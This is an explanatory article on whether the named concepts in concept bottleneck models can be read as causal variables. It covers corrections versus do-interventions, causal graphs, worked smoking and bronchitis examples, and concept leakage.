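# Can the named concepts in concept bottleneck models be trusted as causal variables?

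## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is a causal variable?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of properties with human-readable names, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Researchers call these properties concepts. A doctor who disagrees with the model's answer can read the list, overwrite an entry she disputes and see whether the answer changes. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into an answer through layers of unnamed numbers, so she couldn't tell which step went wrong.

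This ability can lead users to interpret the concepts causally. If the predicted severity of arthritis falls when a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the list, she may conclude that the bone spur was a cause of the model's prediction. She may also conclude that bone spurs make arthritis severe, which is a claim about knees rather than the model. The concept's name doesn't establish whether either conclusion is true. To judge them, we need to know something about how these models work and what causal theory means by a variable and by setting it.

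### The architecture and its training

In 2009, researchers built models that recognised faces and animals by first predicting named attributes. End-to-end networks, which learn to get from input to answer without named steps, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the earlier approach in the form that most later work builds on.

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes an input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and returns k numbers, one per concept. The task predictor, f, takes those k numbers and returns the prediction, ŷ = f(g(x)). The k numbers make up the concept layer, which is a bottleneck because information in the input can reach the prediction only through it. A developer can easily convert an existing network by resizing one layer to k units and adding a penalty that trains each unit to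 match its concept.

The penalty requires concept labels, so every training example consists of an input, its true concept values and the true answer. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients at risk of the disease. The answer was a four-level severity grade, and the ten concepts were features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists had also graded. For birds, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The bird labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was_labeled that way. A bird's concept labels therefore describe its species and may be wrong for the individual in the photograph. After training, the model predicts the concepts itself and needs no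 labels.

Training has two errors to reduce, one on the concepts and one on the answer, and there are three usual ways to combine them. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels while the encoder learns to predict those labels, and the two parts meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training the encoder learns first, and the task predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

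task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ is a number that the developer picks. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on test data. The knee figures are root mean squared errors on a grade that runs from 0 to 3, and the bird figures are shares of misclassified photographs.

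| Training | What the task predictor learns from | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck increased error on the bird task but not on the knee task, and joint training removed most of that increase. The joint bird model used a λ of only 0.01, and Koh and colleagues attribute its lower error to the freedom to modify the concepts in favour of the task. That freedom matters for the causal reading because joint training rewards an encoder for concept values that help predict the answer as well as for values that are true, and a helpful value can be false.

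A concept bottleneck model can pass concepts to the task predictor as hard or soft values. A hard concept is a yes or no, which the model gets by applying a threshold, such as 0.5, to the predicted probability. A soft concept is the probability itself. With a threshold of 0.5, birds that score 0.97 and 0.55 for "red wing" both become a yes, while soft concepts preserve the difference. Soft concepts help accuracy, but they also allow leakage, which is information in a concept's representation beyond what the true concept value contains.

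### Overwriting a concept

To correct a concept, the user replaces its predicted value with the true value, and the task predictor computes the answer again. The encoder does not run again, so the other concepts keep their predicted values. Koh and colleagues simulated the user with a program that looked up the true labels, and corrected the knee concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This 2020 result prompted much of the interest in the method. The researchers suggested that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

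The procedure was less simple for birds. In the sequential and joint bird models, the encoder outputs a raw score that can be any number, and no score is the "true" one for a red wing. Even in the original work, the researchers therefore had to decide what "setting the concept" meant. They set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values when the attribute was present, and to the 5th percentile when it was absent. They also changed related attributes together, so one query about wing colour set every wing-colour concept.

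### When the concepts do not suffice

A strict bottleneck can only be as accurate as its concepts allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset of clothing pictures, where the concept "Tops" applies to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A model given only that concept cannot tell the three classes apart, so the concept set is incomplete. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept set C as incomplete when the conditional entropy H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that the answer Y is still uncertain when the true value of every concept is known. Incomplete sets are common because labels cost money, developers want short explanations, and nobody may know which concepts the task requires.

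Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, responded by giving each concept more room. Their model represents a concept by a vector, the concept embedding, in place of a single number. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and estimates from the pair a probability p that the concept is present. The task predictor receives the mixture

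v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

Suppose the model gives "white wings" a probability p of 0.1, but an expert knows that the wings are white. She sets p to 1, so the task predictor receives v⁺ instead of a blend that was nine-tenths v⁻. To prepare the model for such changes, the researchers randomly replaced each concept's probability with its true value a quarter of the time during training.

One test of the concept embedding model used photographs of celebrities with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 64 cases, so no strict bottleneck with hard concepts could have done well. The concept embedding model beat even a network trained without concepts by about 5%. On an artificial task with an incomplete concept set, it beat hard and soft bottlenecks by up to 45%.

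A more direct remedy is a residual channel, an unnamed path that carries input information to the task predictor beside the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already suggested one, but warned that it may also carry information about the concept a user is trying to change, so that changing the named concept no longer changes everything the predictor receives about it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that this problem persists in current models, where corrections often leave the residual variables unchanged. The paper's own model learns how concepts and residual variables vary together, and adjusts the residual variables when a user corrects a concept.

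Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, place these designs in one scheme. Each has an encoder for the concepts c, a second encoder for the channel z, and a task predictor that uses both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summed over c and z.

The channel may be a block of unnamed numbers, or a switch that selects which of several learned rules to apply to the concepts. Debot and Marra also count concept embeddings as a channel, with the vectors v⁺ and v⁻ in the role of z. The model's construction supports this view, because v⁺ still differs from one photograph to the next after a user has set "white wings" to true, and the task predictor can use the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had described their model as one in which all information flows through the concepts, because the concept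 labels supervise the whole embedding. But they also found that embeddings of birds with the same value for a concept formed clusters by species.

Debot and Marra measure how heavily a model relies on its channel by running it twice, once normally and once with a channel value that does not depend on the input, and counting how often the two answers agree. Agreement was low for models they had trained only for accuracy, in some cases even on the task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts contain everything the answer requires. This is partly because a simple task predictor may need help combining concepts. For example, a linear layer cannot compute "exactly one of these two is present", but the channel can supply the missing combinations. However, models with a flexible task predictor, which did not need this help, also used the channel. When Debot and Marra penalised disagreement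 between the two runs, the largest weights in a linear model that classified faces as young or not moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", and its accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Causal theory starts from variables and claims about which variables affect which. For example, smoking (S) can cause bronchitis (B), which causes breathlessness (D). Smoking can also cause breathlessness in other ways, for instance through other lung damage. A causal graph draws these claims as arrows from direct causes to effects (S → B, B → D and S → D) and contains no loops.

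A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

- S = f_S(U_S)
- B = f_B(S, U_B)
- D = f_D(S, B, U_D)

Each U stands for everything outside the graph that affects the variable, such as inherited traits or air pollution. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms, in which S, B and D are endogenous variables, because the equations determine them, and the Us are exogenous. The model also specifies how probable the different values of the Us are. Each equation describes how the variable on the left gets its value, not only what it equals, so one cannot rearrange it to compute smoking from bronchitis as though bronchitis caused smoking.

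Some invented figures show what this adds to ordinary statistics. Suppose that half of all people smoke, that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have bronchitis, and that the following shares of people are breathless:

| | No bronchitis | Bronchitis |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 30% |
| Smokers | 40% | 60% |

Within each row, bronchitis adds 20 percentage points to the rate of breathlessness. If we ignore smoking, 54% of people with bronchitis are breathless, against 16% of those without it, a gap of 38 points. The extra 18 points come from smoking, because most people with bronchitis smoke and smoking has its own effect on breathing. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated beyond any effect of one on the other.

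The comparison of 54% with 16% is an example of conditioning. To condition on bronchitis is to look only at people who happen to have it, and the formula is

P(D | B) = Σ P(D | B, s) · P(s | B), summed over the values s of smoking.

A do-intervention asks what would happen if somebody gave people bronchitis, or cured it, regardless of their habits. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, describe the operation as surgery on the model. One replaces the equation for B with a constant and removes every arrow that points into B. Smoking then has its usual effect on breathing but none on bronchitis, so its share in the population stays at one half:

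P(D | do(B)) = Σ P(D | B, s) · P(s), summed over the values s of smoking.

This gives breathlessness rates of 45% with bronchitis and 25% without it, and the 20-point difference is the true effect. The two formulas differ only in the weight on smoking, which is P(s | B) in the first and P(s) in the second.

The direction of causation matters as much as confounding. Learning that someone is breathless raises the probability of bronchitis from 50% to 77%. Making someone breathless, say by having them run upstairs, leaves the probability at 50%, because breathlessness doesn't cause bronchitis (no arrow runs from D to B).

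### The flat graph of the standard model

Drawn as a causal graph, the standard concept bottleneck model has the same shape for every subject. Arrows run from the input to each concept and from each concept to the answer, but none connect the concepts. Dominici and colleagues point out that this assumes that concepts do not affect one another and that every concept directly causes the answer. In their example, a standard model that predicts insurance premiums may treat "smoking" and several health conditions as separate concepts, so when a user changes "smoking", the health conditions stay the same.

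The figures above show how large an error this can produce. Consider a model with the concepts "smoker" and "bronchitis" that has learnt the table of breathlessness perfectly. Overwriting "smoker" from no to yes, with "bronchitis" left alone, raises the predicted risk by 30 points. In the population, changing do(S = no) to do(S = yes) raises the actual risk by 42 points, from 14% to 56%, because smoking also causes bronchitis. The model predicts every patient's risk correctly, but overwriting "smoker" leaves out this part of the effect because the model's graph has no arrow from "smoker" to "bronchitis".

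Reversing an arrow in a causal graph does more damage than omitting it. De Felice and colleagues imagine a model that bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on the concepts "smoking" and "cough". Both are useful evidence, but anyone who reads them as causes will infer that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. The cough is a symptom, so suppressing it changes the evidence without affecting the disease.

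De Felice and colleagues also counted the flat graph's mistakes on simulated data for which they knew the true graph. Their smallest medical example, a textbook network called Asia, has eight variables, including smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness, and eight true arrows. The flat graph makes eleven mistakes. It draws seven arrows into breathlessness, five of them wrong, and omits six of the true arrows. On a weather-forecasting network with 66 true arrows, it makes 117 mistakes. These networks contain long causal chains by design, so the counts show how badly a flat graph can fit but are little evidence of how well it fits a typical task. The flat graph can also be wrong for tasks without such chains. A bird's wing colour does not cause it to be a crow, and any arrow between the two would run from species to wing colour. The link between bone spurs and the knee grade is partly a matter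 of definition, since radiologists use the spurs to assign the grade.

The flat graph accurately describes the program, since each concept value feeds directly into the task predictor. A user goes wrong by assuming that the arrows also show what causes what in the patient or the bird. Koh and colleagues themselves stated that a concept need not cause the answer. They gave the example of swelling, which can be highly correlated with the grade of arthritis without causing it, and noted that correcting a predicted swelling value can still improve the prediction.

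### Four conditions for a causal variable

A concept must meet four conditions to be a causal variable in the full sense, where a user can learn what changing it in the world would do by changing it in the model.

1. **Its value measures the named thing.** A unit with the label "bone spur" has to respond to bone spurs, and not to something that usually accompanies them. Koh and colleagues make the validity of any overwriting depend on this match, and estimate it by the accuracy of the concept predictions on held-out data. They warn that a model relying on a spurious cue can also score well if the held-out data contain the same cue.

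2. **It carries nothing else.** If the value of "white wings" also contains hints about the species, a change in the answer after overwriting may be due to the loss of the hints. A residual channel that duplicates the concept causes the opposite problem, since the old value remains available to the task predictor after the user has replaced it.

3. **Setting it has a defined meaning.** The user may be reporting a fact that the encoder missed, which is a correction, or supposing that somebody changed the patient, which is a do-intervention. Each has its own consequences for the remaining concepts, and the model has to implement the one that the user intends.

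4. **Its effects agree with those in the world.** De Felice and colleagues call a model causally reliable when the structure of its decision process is consistent with the causal mechanisms of the thing it predicts. A "cough" concept that detects coughing without error and carries no other information still fails here if switching it off lowers the predicted risk of cancer.

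## Is changing a concept a correction or a causal intervention?

Papers on concept bottleneck models use the word "intervention" for three different things. A radiologist who changes "bone spur" from no to yes may be correcting the model to match what she sees on the X-ray, asking what would happen if the patient developed a bone spur, or testing how the model responds to the change. The edit is the same in each case, but the right answer depends on which she meant.

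Koh and colleagues introduced the term "test-time intervention" for overwriting a predicted concept. They thought it useful where people can identify a concept, such as wing colour, more easily than the exact species. In causal theory, an intervention would change the bird itself, for example by painting its wing, whereas a birdwatcher who identifies the wing colour only learns something about the bird.

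### Three acts with one name

A correction changes our knowledge of the patient but not the patient herself, so it is evidence. Evidence changes the probability of causes as well as effects. If a doctor reports bronchitis, breathlessness becomes more likely because bronchitis causes it, and smoking becomes more likely because smokers get bronchitis more often. In probability theory, updating on evidence in this way is called conditioning.

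A do-intervention changes the patient. For example, if an infection gives her bronchitis, she becomes more likely to be breathless but no more likely to have been a smoker.

Clamping a concept, which overwrites its value and leaves the other predictions as they were, is a do-intervention on the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 paper, treats programs as causal systems and defines a hard intervention as replacing some of a system's mechanisms with constant functions. On this view, many computational models count as causal models, provided that someone can divide them into variables and say what intervening on those variables means. The interventions should also be modular, so that two interventions on different variables give the same result in either order. Clamping meets this condition. It shows what the program returns when a concept is set to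 a given value, but it shows what would happen to the patient only if the causal relations in the program match those in her body.

### A worked example

A new example with invented figures shows how much the three acts can differ. As before, smoking causes bronchitis, and both cause breathlessness. The probability of bronchitis is 0.6 for smokers and 0.3 for non-smokers. The probability of breathlessness is 0.9 with both, 0.7 with bronchitis only, 0.3 with smoking only and 0.1 with neither.

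The model's input is a photograph of the patient's fingers, which is evidence only about smoking and puts the probability of smoking at 0.2. The best prediction for bronchitis is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. Suppose that the encoder outputs exactly these two probabilities and that the task predictor has learnt the breathlessness figures perfectly. Before anyone changes a concept, the predicted probability of breathlessness is also about 0.36.

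If a user now sets bronchitis to true, clamping keeps the probability of smoking at 0.2, and the answer becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. A do-intervention gives the same number, because giving somebody bronchitis doesn't change their smoking history. But if the user is recording a doctor's finding, the probability of smoking should rise to 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.36, or one third, and the answer to about 0.77.

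Suppose the user sets smoking to true instead. Clamping leaves bronchitis at 0.36, so the answer is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.52. A do-intervention raises bronchitis to 0.6 and the answer to 0.66. Treating the change as evidence also gives 0.66, because smoking has no causes in this graph whose probabilities could change.

| Concept set to true | Clamping | Do-intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
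| Bronchitis | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Smoking | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Clamping misses the changed concept's effects on other concepts. A do-intervention captures those effects by propagating the change from causes to effects, but it misses what can be inferred from a correction about the changed concept's causes. If the doctor is reporting facts, only the method in the last column gives both right answers.

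The error on bronchitis is only three percentage points because smoking has a modest effect of its own on breathing in these figures. The error can be much larger. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains an extreme case in which a hidden cause U is 1 with probability p, and two variables X and Y copy it. If X is observed to be 1, Y is certain to be 1. Forcing X to 1 does not affect U, so the probability that Y is 1 stays at p. With p at 0.2, changing X to 1 therefore puts the probability that Y is 1 at 1 if the change is treated as a correction, but at 0.2 if it is treated as an intervention.

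The error from clamping also depends on how well the model can already infer the other concepts from the input. Suppose the patient has also had a chest film, which shows signs that are twenty times as likely with bronchitis as without it. The encoder now gives bronchitis a probability of about 0.92. If the doctor then reports that the patient smokes, clamping gives a probability of 0.85 for breathlessness, while using all the evidence gives 0.88. The gap has shrunk from 14 points to 3 because the film had already supplied most of what the report of smoking could add about bronchitis. Clamping is therefore a reasonable shortcut only when the encoder can predict every concept well from the input.

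### How the papers use the word

De Felice and colleagues remark in a footnote that corrections can be seen as a special case of do-interventions, in which the user sets a variable to its true value. This describes the patient correctly, since giving bronchitis to somebody who already has it changes nothing. But the user has also learnt that the patient has bronchitis, and the do-operator alone doesn't account for that. The probability is 0.74 under do(bronchitis) for a patient whose lungs nobody has examined, but 0.77 for a patient found to have bronchitis without any intervention, and applying do(bronchitis) to her as well leaves it at 0.77.

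Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, criticise clamping for ignoring the causal dependencies among concepts. They write a correction of the j-th concept as do_j and pass its consequences along a causal graph. But they motivate this by saying that knowing a patient smokes should make lung cancer more likely, which is a claim about evidence. The evidential and interventional readings agree in this example because smoking is the cause. Knowing that a patient has lung cancer should also make smoking more likely, but a do-intervention on lung cancer would not produce that update. The circuit in their model can compute ordinary conditional probabilities as well as interventional ones, so they could have treated corrections as evidence instead.

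The tests in both papers do little to show the difference, because both teams corrected concepts in order of their depth in the causal graph, starting with those that have no causes in it. When such a test reaches bronchitis, smoking usually has its true value already, so correcting bronchitis adds no information about smoking. If the patient is a smoker, for example, do and evidence both give 0.9. De Felice and colleagues also scored accuracy only on the variables downstream of the corrections, which leaves out any revision of causes. They defend the order as the only one that agrees with real causal relationships. That is a good reason if users are changing the world, but a doctor correcting mistakes starts with whichever one she notices, which may well be a symptom.

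Evidence is the natural reading of corrections in Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their example, a user looking at a yellow warbler tells the model that the bird's primary colour is yellow. They ask why the probability of a yellow belly should not rise too, and fault standard models for making poor use of the knowledge gained. Their own model predicts how the raw scores of all concepts vary together, and conditions on the correction. With one corrected concept and one other, the update is

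change in the other score = (covariance / variance of the corrected score) × change in the corrected score.

Covariance has no direction, so this update changes the predictions for a concept's causes as well as its effects. Correcting bronchitis to "present" would raise the predicted probability of smoking, and vice versa. In the bird example, neither colour causes the other, because both depend on the species. Painting the rest of the bird would not change the colour of its belly, so the update that Vandenhirtz and colleagues want makes sense only as an inference from evidence. They nevertheless call the procedure an intervention and describe its effect on the remaining concepts.

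Treating a correction as evidence also makes it harder to decide which number to enter. Vandenhirtz and colleagues noticed that the model's own score may already be higher than the 95th percentile, which Koh and colleagues enter for a concept that is present. Confirming "yellow" would then lower its score, and the score for "yellow belly" would fall too. They therefore search for a value that moves the score in the direction of the correction, but not so far that it overrides the model's predictions for the other concepts.

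Dominici and colleagues distinguish "ground-truth interventions", which correct a wrong prediction, from do-interventions, which set a variable to any constant to explore the model's decision process and may override an earlier correction. The two differ in purpose, but both propagate only from causes to effects. The model infers the outside factors for each variable from the input alone, so changing an effect never changes the predicted cause. Dominici and colleagues present this as a guarantee. Do-interventions need it, but in a correction it means that the model ignores the evidence the corrected effect provides about its cause. Dominici and colleagues also use the do-operator in training, as notation for feeding true labels to the part of the model that predicts each variable from the others.

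*DiConStruct* (2024), a method that explains an existing classifier through concepts, uses the notation of a causal intervention but computes the effect of a correction. To find a concept's "total causal effect", it applies do(C := 1) or do(C := 0), removes the concept's causes, and computes the new output while holding all other concept predictions fixed. In the smoking example, switching smoking from absent to present in this way raises breathlessness by 20 points. The total effect is 38 points, because smoking also raises breathlessness by 18 points through bronchitis.

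The table applies each procedure to the smoking example, assuming every model with a causal graph has the arrow from smoking to bronchitis.

| Work | Term or notation | Does setting smoking update bronchitis? | Does setting bronchitis update smoking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Test-time intervention | No | No |
| *DiConStruct* | do(C := 1) | No | No |
| De Felice and colleagues | Special case of do | Yes | No |
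| Chen and Zhao | do_j | Yes | No |
| Dominici and colleagues | Ground-truth intervention, separate from do | Yes | No |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Intervention, computed by conditioning | Yes | Yes |

### Which correlations should a correction use?

De Felice and colleagues object to the last row. They argue that a stochastic concept bottleneck model changes concepts through spurious correlations, whereas their own model changes only concepts that are causally related. The objection is sound if the user is changing something in the world. It is too strong if the user is correcting a concept's predicted value, because a correlation can be informative even when the corrected concept doesn't cause the other one, as with the warbler's belly.

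Conditioning on a corrected concept is riskier when the correlation it relies on may not last. De Felice and colleagues built a set of handwritten digits in which all the odd digits are green during training and all the even ones are green during testing. A model that treats colour as evidence of parity learns that green means odd. If a user then corrects the colour of a test digit to green, conditioning pushes the prediction towards odd, even though the green digits are now even. In a model without an arrow between colour and parity, the correction would not affect the parity prediction and so would not cause this mistake.

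The better method therefore depends on which relationships between concepts will still hold when people use the model. If the concepts vary together as they did in training, conditioning gets the most information from a correction. Passing the correction only from causes to their effects loses some of that information but protects against correlations that may disappear. The protection is worth the loss for the coloured digits, whose colours the researchers assigned arbitrarily, but much less so for bronchitis and smoking. Smoking causes bronchitis, so a correction to bronchitis is evidence about smoking even though the causal arrow points the other way.

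*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related complaint about interpretability research in general. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence they require. The lowest rung covers what one would observe, the middle rung covers what would happen after an intervention, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. According to the paper, researchers often make higher-rung claims from lowest-rung evidence, and interventions that work on benchmarks often fail under distribution shift. Its running example is the refusal of harmful requests, but the complaint also applies to concept models. Clamping a concept gives interventional evidence about the program, but what the program learnt about patients may still be only correlation.

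### Asking "what if?" about one patient

A user who wants a do-intervention usually wants it for the patient in front of her. The calculation must then combine a change to one concept with the evidence in that patient's image, and Chen and Zhao show why this is difficult. If the concepts A are the only direct causes of the image X, the answer is

P(A | X) after do_j ∝ [P(A) after do_j / P(A)] × P(A | X).

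The smoking example meets this condition, so we can check the formula on it. Given the photograph, the probability of smoking with bronchitis is 0.12, and the probability of bronchitis without smoking is 0.24. Rescaling them to sum to one gives one third and two thirds, which is the evidence reading. The ratio in brackets is 1/0.6 for smokers and 1/0.3 for non-smokers. Multiplying by this ratio before rescaling cancels the evidence that bronchitis provides about smoking and gives 0.2 and 0.8, the original probabilities, as a do-intervention requires.

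Real images seldom meet the condition. Age, the camera and many unnamed features also affect a chest X-ray, and some concepts may be effects of what the image records rather than causes of it. The exact answer would then require a model of how the image would have looked after the change, which Chen and Zhao consider too hard to learn from ordinary data. They instead use a weighted compromise between the clamped prediction, which keeps the evidence in the image, and the distribution the intervention would produce in the whole population, which follows the causal graph.

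In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) call a class of models causally interpretable if the model and observational data are enough to evaluate its answers to counterfactual questions, the top rung of Pearl's ladder. In their example, a model rates the attractiveness of a face using smiling, high cheekbones and gender as features, and a user asks what it would have predicted if the person had smiled. A smile can also lift the cheekbones, so changing "smiling" alone may describe a face that doesn't exist. They show that neither ordinary black-box predictors nor concept-based ones are causally interpretable in general. Even if we ask only what the model would have predicted for a changed face, and not whether it is right about the world, the model and observational data may not be enough to answer.

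### Transparent models and reliable models

Dominici and colleagues call a model causally transparent if users can answer interventional and counterfactual questions about how it reaches its predictions. Such a model can still be wrong about the structure of the world. De Felice and colleagues set a separate standard, causal reliability, which concerns whether the model agrees with the world.

Dominici and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that predicts heart attacks by the rule

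lung cancer → smoking → heart attack.

The model infers smoking from lung cancer, and then heart attacks from smoking. It may predict well, since people with lung cancer are more likely to have smoked. It is also transparent, because anyone can use its rule to work out what it will do after any change. But smoking causes lung cancer, not the reverse. If a user sets lung cancer to true, the model's value for smoking rises, although giving someone cancer would not make them a smoker. If the user sets smoking to false, the value for lung cancer does not change, although preventing people from smoking would prevent many cancers.

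Dominici and colleagues report a similar experimental result in the same paper. They took a photograph of a smiling face for which their model had predicted no lipstick and no heavy makeup, and asked what would change if the person wore lipstick. The predictions for "heavy makeup" and "attractive" both switched to yes. This accurately describes the model's behaviour, and lipstick may be good evidence of other makeup. But it does not correctly predict what would happen if the person put on lipstick, because that would not apply the rest of the makeup.

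Transparency is enough for some purposes. Dominici and colleagues describe a model that uses a person's gender to predict income, and income to predict the risk of a heart attack. An auditor who can see that the model predicts income from gender can object to that link as unfair and remove it without knowing what really determines income or heart disease.

The two groups apply the term differently to the standard concept bottleneck model, whose concepts all feed directly into the answer. Dominici and colleagues classify it as not causally transparent because it rests on two assumptions they consider unrealistic, that concepts are causally independent and that all of them directly cause the answer. De Felice and colleagues use a flat model as their example of transparency without reliability. It predicts whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "number" and "colour". The arrows from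 both concepts to the answer are visible, but a digit's colour has no bearing on its parity. De Felice and colleagues' usage fits the definition better when the concepts are hard and there is no residual channel, since a user can then predict the result of overwriting any concepts from the task predictor alone.

A model with the wrong causal graph can also handle some corrections better than one with the true graph. In the smoking example, we can reverse the arrow between smoking and bronchitis and adjust the probabilities so that the model fits the same data. If a doctor then reports bronchitis, the change passes along the reversed arrow, raises the probability of smoking to one third and gives the right answer of 0.77, whereas the model with the true graph gave 0.74. If she reports smoking instead, the reversed model leaves the probability of bronchitis at 0.36 and gives 0.52, when the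 right answer is 0.66. A gain in accuracy after corrections is therefore weak evidence about the direction of an arrow, unless the test includes corrections to effects as well as to causes.

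## Does a concept's value carry only that concept?

The worked examples so far assumed that the number for "bronchitis" held only the model's estimate of bronchitis. In trained models, it often also holds other information that the task predictor can use.

Suppose a model has to tell eagles from penguins, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept's true value can't separate them. But the encoder gives eagles a probability of 0.9 and penguins 0.8, perhaps because a penguin's wings are harder to make out. Both scores count as "present", so a test of concept accuracy finds no mistakes. The task predictor, however, learns to label photographs scoring above 0.85 as eagles and the rest as penguins, so it classifies every bird correctly from a concept that doesn't distinguish them. Joint training makes this worse by rewarding a wider gap between the two scores.

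Leakage undermines the causal reading. The model's graph has an arrow from "has wings" to the answer, but the visibility of the wings decides the answer. Visibility isn't a named concept in the model. It reaches the task predictor through the wing score, so overwriting that score changes the information about both the presence of wings and their visibility. If a user confirms that a penguin has wings, its wing score rises from 0.8 to 1 and the answer switches to "eagle", although the model had been right about the wings. Koh and colleagues stressed that they studied interventions on a predicted value within the model, not on the concept in reality. Leakage undermines even this narrower reading, because the change in the answer no longer shows how the model uses the presence of wings.

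Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the concept list, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. If it does, then when a doctor corrects the grade, the model's recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

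### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays with one concept instead of ten. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the severity grade from the true value of the same concept. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models' error stayed between 0.44 and 0.50. The best of these did almost as well with one concept as the joint model did with all ten (0.42), so its single concept value must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Independently trained models stayed close to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended. They also judged sequentially trained models similar to the oracle, although their error was slightly lower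 for nine of the ten concepts.

That small advantage suggested that leakage doesn't require joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) confirmed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to classify digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always no, and a predictor using the true values could only guess. With sequential training, in which the encoder is trained without the task labels, the model was still right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

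This happens because a classifier computes the probability that an image is a four from how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine that resembles a four can therefore score higher than a zero, though neither is a four, and the scores roughly indicate where each image lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, which they defined by random cuts through the space of images, leaked information in this way, and that the leakage grew with the number of concepts. They warn that even if the predicted probability of tremor is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, tremor itself may not be.

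An incomplete concept set makes leakage more likely. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. A network given the two true concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest possible from those concepts alone. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

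Two plausible repairs failed. An unlabelled unit added for the missing concept didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes learned the other two instead. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still contain information about each other.

In 2022, Marton Havasi and two colleagues proposed passing only hard concepts to the task predictor. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe this as an improvised limit on information. They also credit the 2022 work with linking leakage to incomplete concept sets and proposing an autoregressive version, in which each concept's prediction can depend on earlier ones.

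### How to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare what a predicted concept value reveals about the answer with what the true value reveals. They use mutual information, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), which is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true value, ĉᵢ the predicted value and y the answer. If half the photographs in the wing example show eagles, the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. The true wing value removes none of it and the predicted value removes all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum.

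A concept can also leak information about another concept. For example, the predicted value for "bronchitis" may be a better guide to the predicted value for "smoker" than real bronchitis is to real smoking. The interconcept leakage score measures this excess:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

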